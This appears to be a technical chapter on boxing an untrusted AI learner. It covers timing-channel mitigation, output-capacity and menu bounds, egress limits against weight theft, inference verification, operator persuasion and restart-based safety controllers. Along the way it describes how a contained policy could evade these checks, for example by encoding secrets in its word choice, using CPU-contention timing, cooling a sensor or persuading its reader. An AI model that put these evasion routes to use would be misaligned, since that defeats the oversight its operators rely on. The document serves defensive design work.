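*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a mitigator that sits between a program and its audience and delays the program's outputs so that their timing carries only a limited amount of information. The engineer can choose any limit, but a stricter one makes output slower. Because the mitigator treats the program as a black box, it works just as well around a learner. Zhang and colleagues extended the method to systems that answer requests, such as the computer in the closed room.

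A simple version works like this:

1. The mitigator predicts that every answer will take one second.
2. If an answer is ready early, the mitigator holds it until the predicted time.
3. If an answer isn't ready on time, the mitigator doubles the prediction, for this answer and all later ones, and keeps doubling until the answer is ready.

For example, if four answers are ready after 0.4, 0.9, 2.7 and 0.3 seconds, they appear after 1, 1, 4 and 4 seconds. An epoch is the period between one wrong prediction and the next. Within an epoch every answer arrives exactly on schedule, so an observer learns something new from the delays only when the prediction changes.

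Now suppose that the operator asks 1,000 questions and the boundary prints "no answer" if 64 seconds pass. The prediction can double only six times, from 1 second to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and finally 64. Each doubling happens at one of the 1,000 questions or never happens, which makes 1,001 possibilities. The whole session therefore has at most $1001^6$ possible patterns of delays, and the timing can convey at most

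$$6 \times \log_2 1001 \approx 60 \text{ bits}.$$

Without the mitigator, an observer whose watch shows whole seconds could distinguish 64 different delays for each answer, which gives 6 bits per answer and 6,000 bits in total. A timer accurate to a millisecond would raise the total to nearly 16,000 bits. With the mitigator, the limit stays at 60 bits because there are no additional differences for a better timer to detect.

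The calculation counts the patterns that the mitigator can produce and does not depend on the program, so the limit holds for every policy. The limit also grows slowly. If the operator asks 2,000 questions instead of 1,000, it rises by only 6 bits.

A single answer that takes 40 seconds raises the predicted response time to 64 seconds, and the user then waits 64 seconds for every later answer. A policy can't leak much information this way, but it can easily make the system tedious to use.

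Zhang and colleagues reduce this cost by sorting requests into types with separate predictions, so that slow requests of one type don't immediately delay the others. Each type may cause $l$ wrong predictions before it starts to share the penalties of all the rest. With $M$ requests, $R$ types and a maximum time of $T_w$ for any request, their limit in bits is

$$\log_2(M+1) \times \big[(R-1)(l+1) + \log_2(T_w+1) + 1\big].$$

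With one type, this gives 70 bits for the 1,000 questions above, slightly more than the direct count. Each additional type makes the system faster but raises the limit.

They tested the method on a web page that sends 49 requests to its server. With the requests grouped into only two types, the page took almost three times as long to load as it did without mitigation. With seven types, it took about 30% longer than without mitigation, and the timing of 100,000 requests could leak less than 850 bits. Giving each of the 49 requests its own type made the page hardly any faster than with seven types, but raised the formula's limit on the leak to about 4,900 bits. In the closed room, the operator would have to choose the type of each question, because a learner could use that choice as another way to send a message.

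Sixty bits can encode seven characters of ordinary text. That is too little to send out a copy of the learner but could be a whole password, so whether the limit is low enough depends on what information the learner has access to.

The limit also assumes that the mitigator releases each answer exactly on time. If the mitigator shares a processor with the learner, a policy that keeps the processor busy might delay the release by a few microseconds, which would create a new timing channel. Running the mitigator on its own hardware would make this easier to rule out. The Trustworthy Systems group tested related defences on seL4, including deterministic delivery of a server's responses, and collected 2,000 hours of observations on two timing channels. Measurements like these can expose a leak in the hardware, but they can't prove that there are none.

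## Limiting the permitted output by channel capacity

Even if an engineer closed every unintended channel, the closed room would still have a screen that the learner must be able to use. At 100 characters per message and eight bits per character, a single message can carry 800 bits, over ten times what the timing of 1,000 mitigated answers could leak. The engineer can't control which message the learner picks, but can limit the number of possible messages. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures this choice in bits and provides limits that hold for every policy.

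### Capacity is a maximum

Suppose a sender puts a symbol $X$ into a channel and a receiver sees a symbol $Y$, which noise may have changed. **Mutual information** is the number of bits by which seeing $Y$ reduces the receiver's uncertainty about $X$, on average:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Here $p(x,y)$ is the probability that the sender sends $x$ and the receiver sees $y$, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are the probabilities of each alone. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the fraction is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the receiver learns nothing about $X$.

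Take a wire that carries a 0 or a 1 and flips it one time in ten. A sender that always sends 0 conveys no information. A sender that chooses 1 a tenth of the time conveys about 0.21 bits per use, and one that chooses 0 and 1 equally often conveys about 0.53. The noise is the same in all three cases, so a measurement of one sender's mutual information is a fact about that sender's policy. **Channel capacity** is the largest value that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

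$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

For this wire the maximum is 0.53 bits per use. No policy can exceed it, because the maximum is taken over all policies. Further training may bring a learner closer to the maximum but can't raise it. Shannon also proved that, with long enough codes, a sender can transmit at any rate below capacity with an arbitrarily low error rate, so the limit isn't needlessly strict in the long run.

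For a channel with a bandwidth of $W$ hertz and steady, bell-curve noise, the maximum has a simple formula:

$$C = W \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right) \text{ bits per second}$$

where $S$ is the power of the signal and $N$ the power of the noise. In the support under the glass box, the operator's strongest vibration was one hundredth of the size of the noise, which makes it one ten-thousandth of the power. With a band 1,000 hertz wide, the capacity is 0.14 bits per second, or about 520 bits an hour. Weakening the vibration by another factor of ten reduces this to about five bits an hour.

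### Counting messages

These formulas assume that the noise in each use of the channel is independent and has the same distribution. The channels around a learner often violate this assumption, because the timing mitigator changes its schedule in response to the learner's delays and the operator's next question usually depends on the last answer. Shannon showed in 1956 that letting the sender see what the receiver got doesn't raise a channel's capacity when the noise is independent from one use to the next. It can raise the capacity when the noise depends on earlier noise, because the sender can then partly predict it. A limit calculated without accounting for this could therefore be too low for a learner that reacts to feedback.

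Capacity is also a long-run average. A wire that loses each bit with probability 1/2 has a capacity of half a bit per use, so ten uses convey five bits on average, but one time in 1,024 all ten bits arrive.

It is safer to ignore the noise and count. If the boundary allows at most $N$ different output sequences over a whole session, then for any secret $Z$ inside it,

$$I(Z; \text{output}) \le \log_2 N$$

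because the output can't reveal more about the secret than there is uncertainty in the output itself, and this uncertainty is greatest when all $N$ sequences are equally likely. The learner's observations may influence which sequence it produces, but they can't add to the number available. With $M$ messages to choose from at each of $n$ steps, a given operator can see at most $M^n$ sequences, even if every question depends on the earlier answers. The mitigator's 60-bit limit came from a count of this kind.

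The count has to include everything the observer can distinguish, such as blanks and error messages. It is usually higher than the capacity because it ignores noise. For the wire that flips one bit in ten, the count gives a full bit per use instead of 0.53. Counting doesn't work for signals that can vary continuously, such as the vibration of a support, so there the engineer has to rely on Shannon's formula and measurements of the noise.

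### The menu bound

A limit on bits becomes a limit on harm if the engineer knows how dangerous the messages are on average. Suppose the learner can output only one of $M$ messages. Let $h(m,w)$ be the probability that a particular harm follows when the screen shows message $m$ and the world is in state $w$. The learner may know $w$ and choose the worst message for it. Even so,

$$\Pr_{\text{policy}}[\text{harm}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_m h(m,w)\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_w\Big[\sum_m h(m,w)\Big] \;=\; M \times \Pr_{\text{random}}[\text{harm}]$$

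where $\mathbb{E}_w$ is an average over the states of the world. No choice can do more damage than the worst message, and the largest of several non-negative numbers can't exceed their sum. The last step holds because a message drawn uniformly at random causes harm with the average of the $M$ probabilities, which is their sum divided by $M$.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of 1,024 candidate alloys to cast first. The learner answers with a number from the list, which takes ten bits. If a randomly chosen alloy would cause a serious accident with probability one in a million, no policy can cause one with probability above 1,024 in a million, or about one in a thousand. A policy reaches this limit if at most one alloy is dangerous at a time and the policy always picks it.

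Each extra bit doubles the limit. At 20 bits the limit passes 100%, so it guarantees nothing. At 8,000 bits, which is only 1,000 characters of text, the multiplier has 2,409 digits, and no realistic baseline is small enough to offset it.

The same argument limits how much good the learner can do, since "harm" in the derivation can stand for any outcome. If one alloy in 500 is excellent, ten bits of output may be enough to pick an excellent one every time. If only one in a billion is excellent, ten bits can't raise the chance of picking one above about one in a million. A tight limit on output therefore suits problems where good answers are fairly common and disasters are very rare.

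The baseline is the difficult part in practice. With 1,024 messages, people can read them all, but they also have to judge what a reader would do with each one. Someone who would ignore a random suggestion may spend millions on the same suggestion from a system they trust. The baseline should therefore be the risk when a randomly drawn message replaces the learner's answer and the reader still believes the learner chose it. The learner also must not write the list of messages, because then every message on it could be dangerous.

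*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) develops this idea for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rorke worry that most oracles would be motivated to manipulate their users through the content of the answers. One of their two remedies is a low-bandwidth oracle, which picks its answer from a list. This leaves very little room for manipulation, and the menu bound quantifies how little. A hundred ten-bit answers amount to a 1,000-bit message, so the engineer has to state how many questions the guarantee covers.

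### Ten bits of help

Whether a ten-bit channel is worth having depends on the task. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, tested it with two models from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the small Haiku and the large Opus:

1. Haiku tries to solve a problem.
2. It writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, such as whether a particular step is correct.
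3. Opus answers each question with "yes" or "no".
4. Haiku revises its solution in light of the answers.

Opus can work out Haiku's questions by running its own copy of Haiku, so only the ten answers have to cross from one model to the other. As a control, the researchers had Haiku answer its own questions. The table covers problems that Haiku first got wrong and a larger model could solve:

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved with Opus's answers | Solved with Haiku's own answers |
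|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 110 | 23.3% | 19.1% |
| MATH, geometry | 51 | 37.3% | 28.1% |
| MATH, number theory | 12 | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 44 | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 34 | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 7.9% | 6.5% |

The paper's headline figure, that ten bits recover up to 72% of the gap between the models, comes from only 12 problems, and Haiku recovered nearly as many without help. In 31% of the recovered cases, Opus had answered "yes" to everything, so Haiku found the mistake by rechecking its own work. Opus also had the reference answer, which a real oracle wouldn't have. The ten bits themselves seem to have contributed little. Recovery on the expert questions rose to 13.1% when Opus also wrote the yes/no questions, but in a real deployment those would have to cross the boundary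 too, which would take far more than ten bits.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the most capable models could communicate only through yes-or-no answers, while a weaker gateway model writes all the text that users see. Ten answers then select one of at most 1,024 texts. The menu bound applies to every policy the large model could have, with the risk from random answers as the baseline, but only if the gateway is deterministic and the large model played no part in training it.

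### Egress limits and stolen weights

Ten bits of output are useless to a company that sells text to millions of people. Large providers send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, and at that volume the menu bound gives readers no protection, though it can still protect a very large secret.

The weights of a large model fill about a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Suppose a thief needs to reproduce a secret of $n$ random bits and the boundary allows $N$ possible outputs. Each possible output has a $1/2^n$ chance of being right, so no policy can give the thief a chance greater than $N/2^n$. If the total output is limited to 100 bits fewer than $n$, his chance of getting the whole secret is at most $1/2^{100}$. A limit of billions of bits is therefore very good protection against theft of the weights, though it would be no protection against a persuasive paragraph.

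An **egress limit** is a cap on the rate at which data may leave a data centre. At 100 kilobytes a second, $10^{12}$ bytes of weights take $10^7$ seconds to leave, or about 116 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a simple model of weight theft that compressing the weights first could cut the transfer time from months to days. The engineer should therefore set the cap by the smallest useful form of the weights, not by their size on disk.

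The cap holds whatever the learner or the thief does, as long as every route out passes through the limiter. It also doesn't depend on detecting suspicious data. Its drawback is that it restricts customers too, since 100 kilobytes a second allows only 8.6 gigabytes a day.

Compressing the text would make room for them. A language model predicts how likely each next token is. If both ends run the same model, a token predicted with probability one half costs one bit to send, and one predicted with probability one in a thousand costs about ten. On real conversations with chatbots, Rinberg and colleagues measured these compressed sizes, as a fraction of the original:

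| Method | Size | Text recovered exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Gzip, a standard compression program | 0.77 | Yes |
| A 7-billion-parameter language model | 0.18 | Yes |
| The same model with a small add-on trained on similar conversations | 0.09 | Yes |

The compression ratio is calculated by counting the original text as if every token in the model's vocabulary were equally likely. That encoding is already more compact than plain characters, so gzip looks worse than usual. On competition mathematics, asking the model to rewrite its answer briefly before compressing it lowered the ratio to between 0.03 and 0.04, but users then receive a different text from the original.

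At a compression ratio of 0.09, the 8.6 gigabytes a day would carry about 96 gigabytes of text, which approaches what a large provider needs. But both ends have to compute exactly the same probabilities. A tiny rounding difference between machines can garble everything after it, so the method needs more determinism than current systems have.

### Checking that the model wrote the text

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) instead reduces the number of possible outputs. It considers a thief who controls the server running the model and hides stolen data in the model's replies.

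A language model chooses each token at random from the probabilities it has calculated, but the random choices all follow from a starting number called a seed. A separate, trusted server can therefore take a logged reply, repeat the calculation with the same seed, and check each token. Honest machines sometimes disagree because of rounding, so the checker has to accept a small set of tokens $A_t$ at each position $t$. A thief who wants to avoid detection can hide at most

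$$\sum_t \log_2 |A_t| \text{ bits}$$

in the reply. This is again a count of possible messages, and the paper's most general theorem has the same form as the $N/2^n$ limit.

The researchers tested the method on 500 real prompts with four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. With the check, the largest model's replies could hide less than 0.5% of the information they could hide without it. At a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper reports the false alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction.

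A stronger result is possible if the recipient of the stolen data doesn't know the seed. In the tests, rounding left the next token in doubt at only about 2% of positions. If each of these positions allows two choices, a 500-token reply can hide about ten bits. Rinberg and colleagues call this model very simplified. It also assumes that the uncertain positions occur independently and that the thief has limited computing power.

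Normally the checker examines only a random sample of replies after the provider sends them, so it detects a theft in progress but doesn't prevent it. The provider could instead hold replies until they pass the check. In either case, the trusted base includes the checker, the logs and the secrecy of the sampling. The method also assumes no covert channels, such as timing.

A more basic problem for containing a learner is that the check establishes only that the model produced the reply. If the learner's own policy is to hide a secret in its choice of words, the rerun produces the same words and the reply passes. Rinberg and colleagues exclude this case in a footnote. Their guarantee holds for every program a thief could install on the server, but only if the model's policy stays fixed. An engineer who trusts the server but not the learner needs a guarantee that holds for every policy the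 learner could acquire. The plain egress limit holds for every such policy and for every server program.

### What the laboratories enforce

In May 2025, when it strengthened the security around Claude Opus 4, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that restrict outbound traffic and let security systems block suspicious flows. It expected to eventually lower the limits enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult. The announcement doesn't give the rate, so outsiders can't repeat the 116-day calculation for Anthropic's models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still lists the controls and says they make the theft of multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. It also says that its protections aren't meant to stop nation-state attackers or sophisticated insiders.

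OpenAI tightened its controls after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In August, OpenAI's listed measures for more capable models included restricted network access, isolated testing environments, and stronger protection and encryption of weights. It required its strictest safeguards for all work involving its Astra models or cyber capabilities, so a significant number of workloads were paused until staff could move them. In September, OpenAI reported that it had strengthened its isolation and network controls during a two-week pause in some training, and that it had restarted a large training run on 28 August.

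These measures are sensible, and some may be strict. But "restricted network access" only names a kind of control, whereas a guarantee for every policy would need a maximum rate, a list of the routes that rate applies to, and an argument that the list is complete.

### Short messages and powerful levers

A cap on output rate can strongly protect a large secret but gives no protection to a very small one. At 100 kilobytes a second, sending out a terabyte of weights takes 116 days, while sending out a 256-bit encryption key takes about a third of a millisecond.

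Moskowitz and Kang argued in *Covert Channels: Here to Stay?* (1994) that capacity alone is not enough to judge how dangerous a channel is, because even a channel with zero capacity can leak something valuable. For example, the timing mitigator's limit per question approaches zero as the session continues, but its 60 bits are enough for a password. Moskowitz and Kang proposed a **small-message criterion**, which specifies the length of a message, the time it takes, and how accurately it has to arrive. An engineer can use it to state a claim such as "no policy can get 128 bits out within an hour with more than a 1% chance that they are all correct". Such a claim is much closer to what the owner of a key wants to know than a rate in bits per second.

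Even a single bit can be disastrous if people have connected it to something powerful. For example, a one-bit limit provides no protection if the operator has agreed to open a valve whenever the screen shows 1. A random bit would open the valve half the time, and the menu bound doubles that baseline, so it allows the valve to open with probability 1.

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd worked out what information can contribute to controlling a physical system. Let $X$ be the system's initial state and $C$ the controller's action. They measure control by how much the action reduces uncertainty about the final state, written $\Delta H$, and prove that

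$$\Delta H_{\text{informed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;C)$$

where $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the greatest reduction a controller can achieve without observing the system. Each bit of information about the system gives at most one extra bit of control. If the controller outside the room learns about the system only from a message of $b$ bits, then $I(X;C)$ is at most $b$, whatever policy wrote the message.

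Suppose a motor can turn a dial with 1,024 positions by any chosen amount. Nobody outside knows the dial's position, so the uncertainty is ten bits, and turning the dial blindly doesn't change that. A four-bit message can tell the controller which sixteenth of the dial the pointer is in. The controller can then turn the dial to bring the pointer into a known range of 64 positions, which leaves six bits of uncertainty.

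But if the dial has a stop at one end, the motor can push the pointer against it and leave it in a known position without any information. In the theorem, this is part of the blind term, which a limit on the message doesn't affect. A cap on bits therefore limits how accurately a learner can steer something outside the room, but not how much force that thing can apply. The cap offers little protection if most of the available actions do damage.

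### The person who reads the output

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, played a boxed AI in two typed conversations, each with a volunteer guarding the box. Both volunteers let him out. This is weak evidence, because he has never published the conversations and a volunteer in a role-play has little to lose by giving in. But it helped persuade many people that the person reading the AI's output will always be the weak point of a box, however secure the rest of it is.

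In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donating to a good cause is very different from releasing a dangerous system, and a trained operator who expects manipulation may be harder to persuade than a member of the public. Still, these results make it unwise to base a guarantee on the operator's resistance to persuasion.

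People who think boxing can work mostly agree that it shouldn't depend on the operator's willpower, and they propose restricting the learner instead. One idea is to train it only on mathematics and science, so that it never learns enough about people to manipulate them. It is hard to know how well this would work, because the choice and wording of the problems reveal something about whoever set them, and a system that designs medicines needs to know a good deal about human beings. Another idea is to remove the human reader, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for an AI that communicates only with a theorem prover. A theorem prover can't be flattered or frightened, though it can have bugs. Armstrong and O'Rorke's list keeps the human reader but prevents the learner from composing its own messages.

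The menu bound explains much of this disagreement. Its baseline measures what the reader would do on seeing each message, so it already accounts for his gullibility. The bound therefore holds even for a very gullible reader if the menu is limited to ten bits and the baseline is well estimated. The sceptics are right that the proof doesn't protect someone reading 1,000 characters of free text, because the bound guarantees nothing at that length, but they would be wrong to conclude that no output is safe to read.

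Sceptics also argue that people won't keep the channel narrow, and this objection seems stronger. A laboratory that receives the number of an alloy will want to know why the learner chose it, and a competing system that explains its answers will probably sell better. A one-page explanation adds thousands of bits to a ten-bit answer. The laboratory could get the explanation from a separate, weaker model, as in the gateway design, but that model might not be able to identify the reason.

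## Limits on force and time, and restarts of the controller

A cap on bits gives little protection when the learner drives a motor or a heater, because the single command "full power" may do damage. But the damage takes time, since even at full power a heater warms a building gradually and a heavy vehicle needs several seconds to pick up speed. If the engineer knows the shortest time in which the machine could reach an unsafe state, trusted software can take over before then, whatever policy was in control.

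### Reachable sets

The **reachable set** of a physical system contains every state it can reach within a given time under any permitted inputs. If a 100-kilogram cart has a motor that can push forwards or backwards with at most 50 newtons, its speed can change by at most 0.5 metres per second each second. Two seconds after starting from rest, the cart is at most 1 metre away and moving at no more than 1 metre per second. These bounds hold whatever software controls the motor, because software can't make the motor stronger or the cart lighter.

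$\text{Reach}_{=T}(x, C)$ is the set of states the system could be in exactly $T$ after state $x$, under controller $C$. $\text{Reach}_{\le T}(x, C)$ also includes every state it could pass through on the way. For an untrusted controller (UC), the calculation allows every input that the motors or heaters can deliver, in any order. Every policy produces one of these input sequences, so anything true of every state in the reachable set holds for every policy.

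The engineer also has to consider momentum. Suppose a fence stands 1.5 metres from the cart. After two seconds the cart can't have hit it, but a cart moving at 1 metre per second needs another metre to stop, even with the motor pushing backwards at full force. Trusted software that takes over then may be too late. To be sure of stopping the cart in time, the software has to take over within about 1.7 seconds.

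### Restarting before damage is possible

Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, use this idea to protect machines from hackers. They assume that a hacker can take over all the software on the machine's controller, including the operating system, and they don't try to detect it. Instead, the controller restarts before the hacker has had time to cause physical damage. The design has four parts:

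- **A read-only software image.** Every restart loads a fresh copy of the original software from memory that nobody can change while the machine runs.
- **An isolated hardware timer.** A separate small chip triggers the restart. It accepts one restart time after each restart and ignores all further requests until the timer has run out.
- **A protected interval.** After each restart the network and debugging ports stay off for a while, so that nobody can get in.
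- **A safety controller.** This simple program keeps the machine safe and does nothing else. It runs during the protected interval, while a second program calculates when the next restart has to happen.

Once the second program finds a safe restart time, it sets the timer, the ports open, and the ordinary controller takes over. If the machine is too close to danger for any restart time to be safe, the protected interval continues, and the safety controller keeps moving the machine away from danger until a safe restart time exists.

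To prove that the safety controller works, Abdi and colleagues approximate the machine with linear equations and construct a quantity, similar to stored energy, that always falls while the safety controller operates the machine. If the quantity starts below a certain level, it therefore stays below that level, which they choose so that every state below it is safe.

### Three conditions

Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of **admissible states**, in which nothing has gone wrong. The **recoverable states** $\mathcal{R}$ are those from which the safety controller, written SC, can keep the machine admissible forever. The restart begins after a time $\delta_r$ and takes $T_r$, and the safety controller then has a further time $T_\alpha$ to bring the machine under control. Theorem 3 of the paper states that no attacker can damage the machine if three conditions hold:

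| Condition | In words | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{Reach}_{\le \delta_r + T_r}(x, \text{UC}) \subseteq \mathcal{S}$ | No input can cause damage before the reboot is complete | Damage while the attacker is in control or the controller is rebooting |
| $\text{Reach}_{\le T_\alpha}(\text{Reach}_{=\delta_r + T_r}(x, \text{UC}), \text{SC}) \subseteq \mathcal{S}$ | From every state the attacker could leave behind, the safety controller avoids damage for the time $T_\alpha$ | A machine that is undamaged but has too much momentum to stop |
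| $\text{Reach}_{=T_\alpha}(\text{Reach}_{=\delta_r + T_r}(x, \text{UC}), \text{SC}) \subseteq \mathcal{R}$ | After that time, the machine is in a recoverable state | A rescue that works at first and fails later |

The proof has three cases, since damage could occur before the end of the reboot, during the time $T_\alpha$, or afterwards. The first two conditions rule out the first two cases. The third condition puts the machine in $\mathcal{R}$, where by definition the safety controller can keep it safe for as long as necessary.

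The reboot counts as time under the attacker's control because the motors and heaters keep carrying out the last command they received. For the same reason, *Reinforcement Learning-based Optimal Control and Software Rejuvenation* (2023), which applies a similar scheme to a drone, adds the reload time to the time under unknown control. Switching off the motors and heaters during the reboot would be safer for a system that only heats, but it would make a helicopter crash.

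The controller must evaluate these conditions while the machine is moving. In a journal version, *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe a fast method that draws a box around the possible states and moves each face outwards at the greatest speed any input allows. The box contains some states the machine could never reach, so the method may order a restart earlier than necessary, but never too late.

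### A store with a heater

Suppose a store is at 24 °C and must not exceed 30 °C, and its heater can warm it by at most 0.5 °C a minute. Even at full power, the temperature takes 12 minutes to reach the limit. If the controller needs 2 minutes to reboot, the restart must begin within 10 minutes.

That calculation leaves no margin for the safety controller. If residual heat in the heating element can warm the store by another 1 °C after the safety controller switches the element off, the temperature must be no higher than 29 °C when the restart ends. The heater can warm the store to 29 °C in 10 minutes, so the restart must begin within 8 minutes. To meet the third condition, the engineer must also show that the cooling system can then bring the store back to a temperature it can hold indefinitely.

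How long the untrusted controller may run depends on the store's temperature at the start of each cycle. At 26 °C, the restart must begin within 4 minutes. At 28 °C, the heater could bring the store to 29 °C during the reboot alone, so the untrusted controller is not allowed to run, and the safety controller stays in control until the store has cooled. A policy that always heats at full power is therefore switched off much of the time.

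### The helicopter and the warehouse

Abdi and colleagues tested the design on a physical two-fan laboratory model helicopter, which can easily become unstable. They also tested it on a simulated warehouse, where the temperature changes slowly, by connecting a real controller to the computer simulation.

| | Helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The fans never hit the surface below | The room stays between 20 and 30 °C |
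| Longest safe restart time | 1.23 seconds | 6,235 seconds (about 1 hour 44 minutes) |
| Reboot time in the availability calculation | 0.39 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Share of time the ordinary controller can run | 64.3% | 99.9% |

The experiments emulated what an attacker might do after breaking in. On the helicopter, one attack stopped the main control program at a random moment, and another replaced the sensor readings inside the software with false ones. In the worst case, a malicious program took over as soon as each protected interval ended and switched off the fans. The helicopter never hit the surface. In the warehouse, with 45 °C outside and 25 °C inside, the attacker turned both heaters on immediately. The controller restarted before the room reached 30 °C, and the safety controller then cooled the room.

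Under the worst-case attack, the helicopter stayed safe but made no progress along its route, because the controller spent almost all its time rebooting or recovering. The theorem guarantees safety for every policy but, as with a box that emits nothing, does not guarantee that any policy will be useful.

The helicopter figures need checking before reuse because the two papers disagree. The 2017 paper gives 1.23 seconds as the time until the restart begins, but the journal version includes the reboot in that time, which leaves only 0.84 seconds before the restart. The papers also list different limits on the motor voltage, 1.1 and 4 volts, and stronger motors would normally enlarge the reachable set. In the journal version, the ordinary controller is available only 51.2% of the time, though that figure uses a different method of averaging.

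For machines that would need impractically frequent restarts, Abdi and colleagues also consider restarting at fixed intervals without checking the three conditions. This can reduce the chance of damage if attacks usually take a long time to succeed. But in one of their examples, the restarts made damage more likely for a long time because each one repeated a risky early period. A policy that attacks immediately can do so after every restart, so fixed intervals don't provide a guarantee that covers every policy unless they also satisfy the theorem.

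### Designs that restart less often

The journal version replaces most restarts with TrustZone, a processor feature that divides a computer into a secure part and an ordinary part. The safety controller and the timing calculation run in the secure part, which interrupts the ordinary part on schedule. Switching takes less than 12 microseconds instead of 390 milliseconds, and the helicopter's ordinary controller can run 85.1% of the time. Because an attacker who takes over the ordinary part can stay there, Abdi and colleagues add an occasional random restart. The trusted base now also includes the processor's separation of the two parts.

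Another approach is to check each command before it takes effect. In *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) let an unverified "mission controller", which may be a neural network, propose a command every 50 milliseconds. A verified decision module calculates what would happen if the command stayed in force for 50 milliseconds, and for 50 milliseconds plus a 250-millisecond reboot. If either outcome is unsafe, the module uses a command from a verified base controller instead. A watchdog timer restarts the computer if these verified programs fail to finish on time.

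This method extends earlier work by the same researchers to nonlinear systems, such as a pendulum balanced upright. They divide the pendulum's states into small cells and discard every cell from which no command leads safely to another remaining cell, repeating this until there are none left to discard. The base controller has a safe command from any remaining cell. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables, and for the six-variable helicopter they used a linear method instead. That calculation took four hours, but it is done only once, before the machine runs.

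The simulated pendulum and the real helicopter stayed safe through faults that included wrong commands and a frozen operating system. But Jagtap and colleagues assume that a fault can stop the trusted programs but never alter them, and that no system-level fault occurs for a short time after each boot. A hostile policy with access to the same memory could break both assumptions. For the guarantee to hold for every policy, something else has to protect the trusted programs, such as a verified kernel or separate hardware. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of such designs, describes BlueBox, a design for drones and other vehicles in which a "safety core" vetoes dangerous commands from a "complex core".

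Restarting the controller only after a crash gives a much weaker guarantee. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) notes that a corrupted controller then stays corrupted until it crashes. A policy that does harm without ever causing a crash would keep control indefinitely.

### Putting a learner in the attacker's place

The three conditions allow for any behavior by the untrusted controller, so they apply to a learner as well as to an attacker. The rest of the design would need changes for a learner, because Abdi and colleagues assume that the original software isn't malicious and that an attacker has to enter through a port. They can therefore trust everything on the controller while the ports are closed. But a learned policy may be dangerous from its first step, and closing the ports doesn't protect against a policy that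 is already on the controller.

The policy therefore has to stay unloaded until the protected interval ends:

1. The hardware timer restarts the controller.
2. The read-only software starts the safety controller, without loading the policy or reading any file the policy could have written.
3. The safety controller brings the machine to a state in which all three conditions hold for some restart time.
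4. The trusted software sets the timer, which then refuses further changes.
5. Only now does the controller load the policy and give it control of the machine.

Because the policy loads last, the learner can keep training, and its latest weights can be kept in ordinary, rewritable storage. Even if a maliciously altered weights file exploits a bug in the program that loads it, the result is just another untrusted controller, and the timer is already running. This protection would fail if the saved image contained the policy. The 2023 drone scheme, for example, can save a copy of its running software just before going online, on the assumption that the software is still clean. That assumption would be unjustified if the copy included a learned policy.

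The read-only storage must also actually block writes. Hounsinou, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *Work-in-Progress*, point out that existing restart designs don't stop an attacker from changing the operating system or application code so that an attack survives a reboot. They propose a secure boot mechanism to restore such systems. Abdi and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that changing the image requires physical access. A product that accepts software updates over the network would break that assumption.

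Some defences against hackers are nearly useless against a learner. *YOLO* resets a machine every few seconds and varies its software to make the next break-in harder. But a learner doesn't need to break in, because step 5 gives it control every time.

The theorem also depends on the sensors reporting correctly, so Abdi and colleagues exclude interference with them. They do allow an attacker to falsify readings inside the untrusted software, because the trusted software takes its own readings after a restart. In the helicopter experiment, the readings and motor commands also passed through a separate Linux computer that did not restart with the controller, so that computer was part of the trusted base.

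A learner with a robot arm might be able to reach the store's thermometer and cool it. If the thermometer reads 24 °C when the air is at 26 °C, the trusted software still allows 8 minutes before the restart, and the store can reach 31 °C by the time the restart finishes. The engineer therefore has to place the sensors and the timer where the machine can't touch them.

An error in the model of the machine can do the same damage. If the engineer leaves out sunshine that adds 0.1 °C a minute, the store can reach 30 °C by the end of the reboot and then 31 °C from the residual heat. Abdi and colleagues' warehouse model assumes that heat moves only by conduction and that the mass of air is constant, so it leaves out the effect of an open door. The engineer can allow for such effects by assuming a higher rate of heating, but the controller then has to restart earlier.

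### Force and speed limits on robots

A robot arm next to a person may need only a fraction of a second to injure them, which is too short for a restart. Engineers therefore limit its force, speed and range of movement all the time. The current international standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), distinguishes mechanical, electro-mechanical and software-based limits on movement. The difference matters a great deal for a learner:

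| Kind of limit | Typical example | When it holds for every policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | A steel block that stops a joint from turning further | If the block can withstand the moving arm |
| Electro-mechanical | A switch that cuts the motor's power at the end of its range | If the learner can't bypass the switch and the arm has room to stop |
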